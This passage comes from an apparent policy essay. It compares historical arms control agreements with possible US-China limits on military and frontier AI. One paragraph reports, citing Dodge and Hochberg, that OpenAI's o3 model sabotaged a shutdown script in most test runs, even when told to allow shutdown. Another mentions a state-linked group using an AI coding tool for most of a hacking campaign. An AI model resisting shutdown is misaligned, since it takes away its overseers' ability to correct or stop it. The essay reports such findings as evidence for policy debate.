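Germany nevertheless followed the rule for the first months of the First World War. Britain, meanwhile, was blockading Germany with its surface fleet. It had armed its merchant ships and told their captains to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. In February 1915 Germany declared that it would sink merchant ships around the British Isles without warning. The United States proposed that both sides use submarines only to stop and search merchant ships. Germany accepted, but Britain refused. German attacks eased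 later that year, after American protests over the sinking of passenger ships, but in January 1917 Germany dropped its remaining restrictions.

The rule applied to everyone, but it would have helped Britain far more than Germany, because Britain could cut off German trade with surface ships, while Germany depended on submarines to cut off British trade. This fits the bargaining theory, which predicts trouble when a limit on conduct shifts power between the two sides.

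Governments reaffirmed the rule in 1930 and 1936 without solving the problem. On the day Britain declared war in 1939, Hitler ordered German submarines to obey the rule, but within weeks he allowed many exceptions. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Restraint in bombing cities broke down for a different reason. When war began in 1939, President Franklin Roosevelt asked the European powers not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany bombed Warsaw anyway, arguing that a 1907 ban covered only "undefended" cities. Poland could do little to retaliate. Hitler was more careful with Britain, which could retaliate, and he reserved for himself any decision to bomb cities in reprisal.

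The British and German air forces both had orders to attack only military targets, but ports, factories and railways were in or near cities, and bombing was very inaccurate. On the night of 24 August 1940, German bombers lost their way and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler responded with the Blitz. Each government believed it was retaliating, and CNAS finds no sign that either had suddenly decided it would gain from bombing the other's cities.

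Schelling's argument about clear lines explains this failure better than the theory of power shifts, which fits it poorly. A rule of "some bombing, but not of civilians" could be broken by accident in a way that "no gas" could not. Londoners could see that they had been bombed, but not that the navigators had made a mistake. An autonomous weapon that misidentified its target could start a similar exchange of attacks even if both governments wanted restraint.

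### Blinding lasers

The 1995 ban on blinding lasers has held so far. Many armies could build such weapons, and CNAS thinks they would have some military use. But the ban still allows "dazzlers", which blind a soldier temporarily and serve much the same purpose, so armies gave up little. The ban also came before any army depended on blinding lasers, and Lamberth and Scharre think early bans can be easier for this reason.

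The ban on blinding laser weapons has no inspections, and they would be difficult because the ban covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently. An inspector could measure a laser's power but would have trouble proving what its designers intended. This has hardly mattered so far, since few armies seem to want such weapons, but one that did could easily claim that its laser was designed for something else.

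### Ships and aircraft at close quarters

In the 1960s, American and Soviet crews regularly harassed each other at sea. Aircraft flew low over ships, and ships bumped each other on purpose or pretended to attack. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber making close passes over an American aircraft carrier crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing the bomber's crew.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. Pedrozo (2012) sets out its main rules in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*. Ships had to keep far enough apart to avoid a collision and stay out of the way of carriers launching aircraft. Crews could not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, shine lights at their bridges or perform aerobatics over them. Each navy could still follow the other as closely as safety allowed, so the agreement did little to limit spying.

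Within two years of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, the number of incidents between the American and Soviet navies had fallen from 100 a year to 40. In 1973 nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the Arab-Israeli war, and Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between them. Relations between the two governments were generally improving in 1972, so the agreement probably wasn't the only reason for these results.

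The agreement also let the navies complain to each other directly and set up a yearly meeting to review what had happened. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) describes how this was tested in 1983, when Soviet ships harassed American and Japanese crews searching for the wreck of a Korean airliner that the Soviet Union had shot down. The United States protested under the agreement. The American admiral in command described the message as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out", and the Soviet navy stopped the harassment.

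The agreement worked less well when the two sides disagreed about where ships were allowed to go. In 1988 Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea, in waters that Moscow claimed as its own. The Americans insisted they had a right to pass through, and the agreement's rules on safe sailing could not settle that dispute.

The United States and China have the same kind of dispute on a much larger scale. The United States flies and sails reconnaissance missions off China's coast, outside its territorial waters, which Washington regards as lawful and Beijing regards as a threat. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane about 70 miles from the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days. Three years earlier, the two countries had agreed to hold regular talks on maritime safety. According to the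 U.S. Naval Institute, the negotiators borrowed much from the 1972 agreement but left out its signalling system.

Pedrozo, a retired American naval officer, argued in 2012 that the United States should not make an agreement with China like the one it had made with the Soviet Union. He cited this dispute over the law of the sea. He also said that most of the harassment came from Chinese fishery and coastal patrols, or from civilian boats working with them, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover. His other objection was that an agreement would treat China's navy as an equal when it had no aircraft carriers. That objection is much weaker now that China has three.

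In November 2014 the US and Chinese defence ministries agreed on rules for encounters at sea, and added rules for aircraft the following year. Both sets were voluntary. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* calls the two countries' understandings ambiguous, and suggests a binding agreement to make them address their different readings of the law.

The rules do not seem to have restrained Chinese pilots much. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2023 China Military Power Report* (2023) counts more than 180 "coercive and risky" intercepts of American aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, which is more than in the previous decade, according to the U.S. Air Force's *U.S. Focuses on Deterrence as China Raises Stakes in Indo-Pacific*. Chinese forces also carried out about 100 risky manoeuvres in the air against American allies and partners. At sea, a Chinese destroyer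 cut across the bow of an American one in June 2023, according to ASPI's *China’s unsafe behaviour against the US*.

These figures come from one side and don't show how many of the 180 intercepts broke the 2014 and 2015 rules, because a flight can be coercive without coming dangerously close. But a senior Pentagon official called the intercepts a "centralized campaign" to change where American forces operated. If so, Chinese commanders had a motive the Soviet navy mostly lacked for breaking the rules, because frightening American crews served that aim.

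The intercepts then fell off suddenly. KTVZ's *China's unsafe interceptions of US military aircraft have dropped off, defense officials say* reports that the last one before the lull was on 24 October 2023, when a Chinese fighter came within 10 feet of an American bomber. The U.S. Department of Defense later confirmed that risky intercepts had become less frequent since late 2023. The rules had not changed, but Xi and Biden met in San Francisco that November. Soon afterwards the two militaries resumed high-level talks, which China had cancelled or ignored for most of the previous two years. The political relationship seems to explain both the rise and the fall in intercepts better than the written rules do.

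### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage, so a government's hackers could still steal fighter jet plans for its armed forces, but not a seed company's research for a competitor.

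*Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American cybersecurity company FireEye, is the best-known attempt to check whether China complied. FireEye examined 72 groups that it believed were based in China or worked for Chinese interests. It found 262 successful break-ins from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States.

The number of break-ins under way each month fell sharply. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports more than 70 in April 2014. Lawfare reads FireEye's chart as showing 60 to 70 a month in 2014 and fewer than 10 from autumn 2015. Each break-in apparently counts in every month it lasted, which would explain how the monthly figures could be so high when the total was only 262.

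These figures make the pledge look very successful, but the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi made it. FireEye offers several other explanations:

- Xi was bringing military hacking under central control, and his campaign against corruption made it riskier for officers to use state equipment for private gain.
- In 2013 FireEye and others had published detailed evidence of Chinese hacking, which made it easier for Washington to confront Beijing.
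- In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese officers with commercial espionage, and in 2015 it threatened sanctions.

FireEye found a further drop just before Xi's visit to Washington, which it thought might have been an effort to avoid embarrassment. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that John Carlin, who had led the US Justice Department's work against economic espionage, pointed to the 2014 charges when discussing the decline. Hackers may also have become better at hiding. FireEye could count only what it detected, mostly among its own customers, and it described the remaining activity as more focused.

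The hacking continued. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups broke into company networks in the United States, Europe and Japan, including those of semiconductor makers and an aerospace company. FireEye often could not tell whether this broke the pledge, because some technology, such as navigation, has both military and commercial uses. It also could not say how much the Chinese government controlled each group. A government accused of breaking the pledge could therefore deny the hacking, its purpose or its own involvement.

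In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals over a hacking campaign that had continued into that year. American officials said the campaign violated the 2015 pledge. China denied the accusation. At best, the pledge helped keep commercial hacking low for a few years.

### A capability limit that lasted

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. These missiles could reach their targets so quickly that leaders might have had only minutes to decide whether an attack was real. The two countries negotiated for seven years and then destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while inspectors watched.

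The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty worked for about a quarter of a century. In 2007 Russia began to complain that China, which had never signed, was free to build the missiles the treaty banned. American strategists also worried about China's missiles. Russia tested a banned missile, and the United States formally accused it of a violation in 2014. Russia always denied breaking the treaty. The United States withdrew in 2019.

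New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in 2011 and expired in 2026. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. It said it would continue to respect the treaty's limits on numbers, but American inspectors could no longer check whether it did.

The 1922 naval treaty did not last as long. It allowed Britain, the United States, Japan, Italy and France battle fleets in the ratio 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.75 : 1.75. Japan resented its lower ranking and let the limits expire in 1936. Fearon's bargaining model would predict this problem with unequal terms. *The Purposes of Arms Control* argues that the United States and Britain wanted the ratio partly for military advantage, and that governments often negotiate limits on weapons for this reason. The INF Treaty avoided unequal terms by setting the same limit, zero, for both countries.

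The INF Treaty outlasted the rules on submarines and city bombing by decades, but it never had to survive a world war, when a government would do almost anything to avoid defeat. A fairer comparison is with the Incidents at Sea Agreement, a limit on conduct that the same two rivals also agreed in peacetime. It was easier to reach, taking less than a year of formal talks, and it outlived the INF Treaty, but it achieved much less.

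### What separates success from failure

Lamberth and Scharre surveyed attempts from ancient times to the present to control weapons. They think success depends on whether states want a limit and whether they can make it work. States want one when they find a weapon horrible or dangerous and do not need it much. They can make it work when the line is clear, they can control their own forces, they can see what others are doing, and few countries have to agree.

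The table applies the main criteria to the cases above. The ratings are rough, and they are not Lamberth and Scharre's own.

| Rule | Advantage from breaking it | Clear line? | Could the other side see a breach? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gas | Small in 1939 | Yes | Yes, at once | Held between armies that could retaliate |
| Warn merchant ships before sinking them | Very large | Yes, but submarines could not obey it safely | Yes | Failed in both world wars |
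| Do not bomb cities | Uncertain | No | Yes, but not whether it was deliberate | Lasted about a year between Britain and Germany |
| No blinding lasers | Small | Fairly | Partly | Has held |
| US-Soviet rules at sea | Small | Fairly | Yes | Mostly held |
| US-China rules at sea and in the air | Moderate for China | Disputed | Yes | Many risky encounters |
| No commercial hacking | Large | No | Slowly, if at all | Held briefly at best |
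| No intermediate-range missiles | Moderate | Yes | Yes, with inspections | Held for about 25 years |

A weapon's military value seems to matter most in whether a limit on it holds. The submarine rule was fairly clear and anyone could see a violation, but Germany would have had to give up its best weapon against Britain to obey it. A weapon's value can change as people learn more about it. Gas seemed promising in 1915 and disappointing by 1939. Governments know little about how useful many military applications of AI will be, so they may not want to commit to limits on them yet.

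Revulsion at a weapon or practice is a poor predictor of whether limits on it will hold. In 1938 the League of Nations unanimously condemned the bombing of civilians, but within seven years air raids had killed hundreds of thousands of them. Armies have mostly obeyed an 1899 ban on bullets that expand inside the body, even though police forces use them because they are less likely to pass through the target and hit someone else. Still, old prohibitions on poison probably helped the ban on gas. Limits on AI have no comparable taboo to build on, except perhaps the widespread dislike of letting machines decide to kill.

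Clear rules helped in most of the successful cases. Complicated rules can also work, as they did in the US-Soviet missile treaties, but Lamberth and Scharre note that those treaties involved only two countries and applied in peacetime. In wartime, a general with only hours to decide is less likely to respect an exception that appears only in the detail of a definition.

The ability to see a breach matters more than formal inspection. The bans on gas, expanding bullets and blinding lasers had no inspectors, but an army knows when it is under gas attack, just as a captain knows when another ship has rammed his. Limits on conduct have this advantage only when the victim can recognise the breach. They lose it with hacking, where the victim may take months to find the intruder and may never prove who was behind the attack.

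Visible breaches matter because the other side tends to respond in kind. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow, who examined 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and found that when one side violated the laws of war, the other almost always did too. Democracies were somewhat slower to abandon a treaty after an enemy broke it, but it was rare for only one side to show restraint.

### Can rivals build on rules of behaviour?

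Kühn and Williams think that traditional nuclear arms control is dead and that rules on behaviour could fill part of the gap. Most of the US-Russian agreements had ended or stopped working by 2023, and China had never been part of them. Beijing opposes limits on its nuclear forces while they are much smaller than American and Russian ones, but it might find it easier to discuss how armed forces behave.

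One proposed form of behavioural arms control would be informal, cover several kinds of weapon and include countries besides the United States and China. Governments would avoid conduct widely seen as destabilising or likely to lead to nuclear war. For example, the United States and China could promise not to attack each other's early-warning satellites or nuclear command systems early in a crisis. They could also agree to spare ports, power grids and hospitals from cyberattacks, and to notify each other before test-launching ballistic missiles.

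Notification of missile launches looks easiest. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to it in 1988, and China already has a similar arrangement with Russia. Each side gives up little, and anyone with the right satellites and radars can detect an unannounced launch. A promise to leave satellites and command systems alone would be worth more but harder to keep. A government that expected a major war would have a strong reason to disable its enemy's systems first, and it could prepare a cyberattack years in advance without being noticed.

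Kühn and Williams admit that somebody has to decide what counts as responsible behaviour, and that the most powerful countries will try to do so. Most of the recent proposals have come from the United States and its allies. China says preventing crises should come before managing them, by which it means American forces should stop operating so close to its coast. Kühn and Williams also accept that the two countries' interests may be too far apart for any of this to work.

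The 2014 and 2015 rules on encounters are probably the best test so far, since they were informal, concerned behaviour and involved the United States and China, but their record is discouraging. They gave pilots a common standard of safe flying but left open whether American aircraft should be in the area at all. A rule on AI could fail in the same way if, for instance, both governments promised "responsible" use while one considered the other's whole programme a threat.

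### Did the agreements hold because they required so little?

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states often keep agreements because they would have done much the same without them. They were replying to scholars who had observed that states usually keep their agreements and concluded that punishment was not very important.

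The *depth* of an agreement can be measured by how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. A speed limit of 200 kilometres an hour would have nearly perfect compliance on a road where nobody drives faster than 120, but it would not slow anyone down. A limit of 60 would change behaviour, but more drivers would be tempted to break it, so it would need more policing. Similarly, deeper agreements between states usually give each side more to gain by cheating and so need a stronger threat of punishment. A good record under shallow agreements is therefore weak evidence of how states would treat a demanding one.

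This objection fits several of the cases. Armies gave up little when they renounced blinding lasers. Chinese hacking was already falling when Xi promised to restrain it, so the pledge achieved far less than the later drop suggests. The 1963 test ban let both superpowers keep testing nuclear weapons underground. Lamberth and Scharre similarly find that arms control works most often for weapons that are not especially valuable.

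It fits the INF Treaty much less well. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed thousands of expensive modern missiles that they would probably have kept otherwise. Inspections and the threat of a new missile race supported the bargain, as Downs and his colleagues would expect. Of the agreements here that lasted, the deepest was therefore a limit on capability, which counts against the view that rivals should always limit conduct alone.

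A shallow agreement can still be useful. The American and Soviet navies did not want their ships to collide, but before 1972 their crews kept taking risks because neither side wanted to back down first. Agreeing on rules made it easier for both to stop. The agreement may not have required much sacrifice, but a collision between nuclear-armed ships could have been disastrous. Shallow agreements can also lead to deeper ones. Lamberth and Scharre point out that successful controls often build on earlier ones, which is a reason to start with easy rules, though harder ones may not follow.

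The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons looks shallow by this standard, because neither the United States nor China seems to have planned to let a machine launch them. Both will probably keep to it, and it could still prevent a terrible mistake if a later government were tempted to automate the decision. But their compliance would be weak evidence that either country would give up a form of AI it expected to help it win a war.

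## Which limits on AI could both Washington and Beijing accept?

The United States and China are most likely to agree on limits that require each to give up little, such as keeping people in charge of nuclear launches and comparing ways to test new models. Both also want to keep terrorists and criminals from using AI to build weapons, although a strict rule on this would burden China more. A deal to slow AI development looks unachievable for now, because each government suspects that a slowdown would help the other.

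### What the American government wants

Trump's main aim is to stay ahead. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed slower development of the most powerful models. Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to TheWrap's *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States would "lose the race to China" if Congress rushed to regulate.

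Trump sounded more open to rules after meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports him saying that they both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and had agreed on some "joint guardrails". But he would not accept regulation that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Bessent made a similar distinction, saying that a human role in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". The administration therefore seems willing to discuss rules on conduct as long as they don't slow American companies down.

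Washington may not want strict rules for its armed forces. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones.

### What the Chinese government wants

China's public position is that AI should stay under human control, that all countries should have a say in the rules, and that the United States should stop restricting China's access to technology. Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), published in November in the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, is unusually frank about the dangers. It warns that the most advanced models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and that AI could develop goals that threaten human survival. It also blames repeated export controls for eroding trust between the major powers and blocking cooperation on military AI.

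*携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), a later article on Qiushi's website, recommends building trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. None of these projects would limit anyone's AI. The article mentions limits on autonomous weapons only as a subject for long-term dialogue. It also rejects a single model of regulation for all countries and objects to any country putting its own security above that of others. The second objection is probably a reference to American export controls.

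Chinese strategists have long distrusted arms control. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire says that leading Chinese military thinkers describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. If both countries froze their AI at today's level, China would stay in second place.

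This suspicion shaped China's reaction to the proposed slowdown. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called in the same essay for slower progress and tighter chip controls on China. Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, called it a "Cold War playbook", Reuters reported in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites Chinese experts who thought Americans on both sides of the debate wanted to contain China. The Foreign Ministry was milder but also criticised "fear-mongering", Global Times reported in *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative*.

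Trump suspects the opposite. After the September summit he told reporters that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Either government could be right, depending on the terms. A pause that only American companies observed would help China catch up, while a cap that held both countries at their present levels would protect the American lead.

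### Could chips or copied models be part of a deal?

Chinese leaders often raise chip controls when they discuss AI, but they have still made easy agreements. When Xi met Biden in Lima in 2024, he used his opening remarks to attack American controls as "small yard, high fences", according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). At the same meeting he agreed that people should control the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2026 Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen summit, where Xi, by Bessent's account, accepted a human role in military decisions.

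Xi might want something in return for a more demanding agreement. Better chips would be awkward for Washington to offer because they would strengthen China in every later negotiation, much as strategic territory does in Fearon's model. Trade concessions carry less of this risk. At the September summit, the two governments reached a consensus on better tariff terms for $30 billion of nonsensitive goods in each direction (*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, The Korea Times, 2026). A similar offer could compensate the country that gave up more under an AI rule, with little effect on which of them leads in AI. Nobody in either government seems to have proposed this.

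The two governments also disagree about *distillation*, training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness". AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the agencies described companies sharing bulk-bought subscriptions among developer teams and routing requests through several pathways to get unauthorised access.

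China's Ministry of Commerce replied that distillation is a neutral technique and that American companies have used it on Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to hold back Chinese firms. But it said it was still ready for talks based on "equality, mutual benefit and win-win cooperation", in the words of Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

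A ban on distilling each other's models would sound fair but hurt China much more, since the best models to copy are American. It would also be hard to define, because a company that asks a model thousands of questions may simply be a heavy user. The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking had similar problems, even though it covered conduct that both governments agreed was wrong.

### Six rules compared

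The table lists six rules the two governments might discuss. They have already agreed on the first, and Bessent says the presidents accepted a loose version of the third. The entries are inferences from the interests described above, because neither government has published a list of what it would give up.

| Rule | What the United States would give up | What China would give up | Is the line clear? | Is the burden equal? |
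|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides on any use of nuclear weapons | Very little | Very little | Yes for the final order, no for the warnings behind it | Nearly |
| No AI-run attacks on nuclear command or vital civilian systems | Some use of its stronger hacking models | A way to offset American military strength | No | Uncertain |
| A person controls targeting | Speed, and drones that work when jammed | The same | Only if a person must approve each target | Depends on war plans |
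| Keep dangerous models from non-state groups | Some freedom to publish models | Much of its freedom to publish models | Only with an agreed test of what is dangerous | No, heavier for China |
| Test and contain models before deployment | Time and some secrecy | Time and some secrecy | Partly | Fairly |
| Wait before a stronger model helps build its successor | Part of its lead | Little at first, but later its own speed | No | No, heavier for the United States at first |

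The nuclear rule is the easiest to accept because each government would probably follow it whatever the other did. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, points out that neither country made its 2024 restraint conditional on the other's. They had to negotiate only when and how to announce it. A stronger version could require people to use other means to confirm an AI system's warning of an attack before a leader acts on it. That might be harder for China to accept, because its smaller nuclear force gives it more reason to fear losing its weapons in a surprise attack.

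A ban on AI-run attacks would protect systems that both countries depend on. According to Qiushi's November essay, criminals used AI to attack water and power systems in several cities in 2026, and investigators traced the attacks to more than one country. But "AI-run" is a poor dividing line, because a government could deny that an attack was AI-run if people did some of the work. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) describes a spying campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool to do 80% to 90% of the work, and people did the rest. The group aimed at about 30 targets and broke into roughly four.

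A promise to leave certain systems alone, like the one Kühn and Williams propose, would be clearer. The two governments might accept this in peacetime for hospitals and power grids. Agreement on nuclear command systems would be harder, particularly if the same satellites and radio links served conventional forces, because disabling them would then bring a large advantage in a war over Taiwan. The rule would also have to address spying, since a hacker who is only looking around a power company's network may have all the access needed to shut it down.

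Neither army seems ready to accept many limits on using AI for targeting. McGuire thinks nuclear weapons are probably "a class of one", and that there is no other military capability for which both governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI. The November understanding does not disprove this, because few generals were planning to let software start a major operation by itself, so promising not to do so gives up very little. A rule that a person must approve each target would be much clearer, but it would prevent many of the uses for which armies want autonomous drones. Two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June would protect human accountability and judgment in the US armed forces, but Congress has not passed them.

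Both governments say they want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals, and Bessent named this as the purpose of a protocol in May. But nearly all of China's models are open, meaning anyone can download and modify them. Anthropic could limit its Mythos model to approved users, but a Chinese company cannot take back a file that thousands of people have copied. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see pressure to restrict open models as an attempt to make its companies less competitive. Washington would also have trouble demanding such restrictions, because the Trump administration's own AI plan encourages American companies to publish open models.

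A weaker rule might still work. The two governments could each require companies to test whether a model helps users make biological weapons before publishing it, and to hold back any model that fails. Most open models would pass, at least for now, so China could keep its general approach of releasing open models. The burden would grow as the models improved.

Testing and containment fit better with what both countries already do. Trump has signed an executive order under which AI companies work with the government to manage the risks of their models, and China has published a framework that classifies AI risks and recommends measures against them. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models also gave both governments a reason to care about containment before release. Neither government is likely to accept common standards or foreign inspectors, since Beijing rejects a single regulatory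 model and the White House opposes "global governance". They could more easily promise to test their own models and tell each other what kinds of test they used. This would set a clear requirement for companies to run tests, but no clear standard for how good the tests must be.

### Would both countries agree to wait?

The most ambitious of the six rules would slow the use of AI to build better AI. In November Amodei proposed that American companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If Washington and Beijing both adopted such a rule, each would have more time to find dangerous faults in a model before they could spread to the next one.

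Like any ban on using strong models for AI research, the rule limits both conduct and capability. Amodei himself told CBS that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down too.

Washington worries that waiting would erode the American lead, which McGuire put at eight months in the spring of 2026. If American companies waited 90 days with each new generation, while Chinese companies did not wait and kept up their present pace, a rough calculation suggests that three waits would use up the whole lead.

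That assumption is doubtful if Chinese developers depend on copying American models. On the day the agencies made their accusation, Bessent said, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." If he is right, an American pause would let China catch up but not overtake. An administration that believes this has less to fear from a pause than one that thinks China can take the lead on its own, although losing the lead would still be a large concession.

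If both countries waited, the gap would probably stay about the same. Beijing fears this because it would be agreeing to remain behind. The wait would start to hold China back only when its companies had models strong enough for the rule to apply. Negotiators could try to narrow the gap by giving the country that is behind a shorter wait, but it is hard to imagine Trump defending that in public.

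Unusually, the leaders of the American companies that the pacing rule would slow have endorsed the general idea. This makes the rule easier to carry out in the United States than most limits on an industry. But Trump remains opposed to a slowdown. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged that serious safety legislation or global cooperation was unlikely before a major incident.

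### The case against any agreement

Dodge and Hochberg think the United States should not make any arms control agreement on AI with China. Dodge studies defence policy at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that China wants to change the world order and is planning for an invasion of Taiwan, so it will use AI to pursue these aims whatever it signs.

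They also expect China to cheat. American courts and officials would enforce an agreement at home, while the Communist Party could ignore it, so equal terms would restrain only the United States. They compare this with Soviet violations of arms control and with Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles, which the victors of the First World War knew about but did not punish. A country that obeys a ban also stops learning about the banned technology while the cheater learns more. They think China would gain from delay even if it didn't cheat, because it is behind.

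They argue that limits on AI cannot be verified by counting, as limits on missiles can. The same model can write a legal brief, a fraudulent email and part of a protein design, with no change that an inspector could see. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote most of that part of their article and helped to develop its ideas.) They also fear that cooperation would spread the technology. Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme gave countries nuclear materials and training for civilian use, some of which later helped weapons programmes.

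Instead, Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, software and access to cloud computing, and to develop AI as fast as possible. They cite estimates that the advantage in these supplies could last five to ten years.

The warning about cheating is serious for any rule that a government could break in secret for a large gain. But the claim that only Americans would be bound is weaker for the kinds of agreement under discussion. The 2024 statement and the November understanding are political promises that no American court will enforce, and Trump could drop them as easily as Xi could. The argument about delay also applies mainly to limits on development, since keeping an American president in control of nuclear weapons does not help China catch up in AI.

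Their history leaves out successes such as the INF Treaty. Their own evidence also shows that people evade export controls. They mention three men whom Singapore charged with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and at least 11 Chinese organisations that sought access to such chips through cloud services. If Washington cannot easily enforce its own controls, then export controls and negotiated limits are both imperfect methods of restraint, and it could use them together.

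Dodge and Hochberg report that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 test runs. When researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still got around the script in 7 of 100. They take this as a sign that it is "incredibly important" to control the spread of the most advanced AI. But keeping chips from China would not stop an American model from resisting its developers, and developing AI as quickly as possible would leave less time to correct it.

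### Two versions of narrow talks

McGuire also wants tighter export controls, but as a way to eventually reach an agreement. He led American policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council. He blames the failure of the 2024 Geneva talks on Beijing, which sent diplomats to meet American technical experts. He expects China to refuse or break any serious limit as long as it thinks it can catch up and does not fear punishment for cheating.

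McGuire sees three ways to change this. Washington could loosen its export controls and hope that a stronger China behaves well. It could wait for a disaster to frighten both countries into cooperating, much as the Cuban missile crisis led to the Moscow-Washington hotline and the partial test ban within nine months. Or, as he recommends, it could hold talks on safety alone while applying "maximum pressure" through export controls. Chinese companies will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms this year, so he thinks closing loopholes in the controls could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. Beijing would then fear American AI enough to value even modest limits on it, and would expect the US to catch any cheating with its better models.

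The model by Roussel and colleagues partly supports this, since a leader with a comfortable margin can safely pause. But a larger lead would also make American promises harder to believe, for the reasons Patell and Guest describe. Pressure might therefore make China more eager for limits on American AI but less confident that the United States would keep to them. Beijing could also respond by relying on its own chips. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200s they could legally buy because they were trying to build their own supply.

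MacCarthy and Schonander want talks without bargaining. Government experts would meet regularly to compare how they find and reduce a few dangers, such as AI-assisted hacking, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cripple essential services. They would also discuss how to test a model before release and how to keep it inside a secure environment. Each country would then act for its own reasons, an approach that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action.

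They would keep export controls, open models and Chinese access to American models off the agenda, and they reject offering chips in exchange for limits on China's open models. They don't want the talks to aim at shared norms yet. They think McGuire's hope for mutual constraints is too close to arms control. They have the same doubts about Triolo's suggestion of "red lines" on issues like cyberattacks and model theft, which they would leave until the two countries had built some trust.

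Such an exchange largely avoids cheating because neither side has promised anything. It could improve safety with little political risk, especially if companies in both countries are making the same mistakes. The experts would still need to be careful what they shared, since a method that makes a model more reliable in a hospital may also make it more reliable in a weapon.

Parallel action works only where each country would act anyway. Neither is likely to stay out of the other's command networks, or delay its best models, without some assurance that its rival is doing the same, so those rules need a bargain. The choice of negotiators is another problem. MacCarthy and Schonander say that both delegations need senior officials and technical experts, but trade negotiators lead the current dialogue.

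### Does political upheaval help or hurt?

Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that rival states are often more willing to sign arms control agreements when a change of leader, public unrest or a similar political shock makes a government less sure of how its rival will behave. She counts about 225 such agreements since 1713, which makes them only slightly more common than wars between states.

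Her explanation depends on what the governments believed beforehand. If each is confident that the other will show restraint, they have little need for a written agreement. When a political change creates some doubt, they may *hedge* by writing the rule down and exchanging a little information. If each is nearly certain that the other will cheat, they sign nothing unless a political change makes them think cooperation might work. They then take a *risk* on an agreement, but only with intensive monitoring.

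Suppose an agreement is worth 1 to a government if its rival complies, and costs it 2 if the rival cheats. Inspections cost 0.2 but reveal cheating early enough to cut the loss to 0.4. A government that sees a 90% chance of cheating will refuse, because even with inspections it expects to lose 0.46. If a new leader takes over in the rival country and the chance falls to 50%, the agreement is worth 0.1 with inspections but still loses 0.5 without them. The government doesn't have to trust its rival. It only has to become less certain of the worst. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

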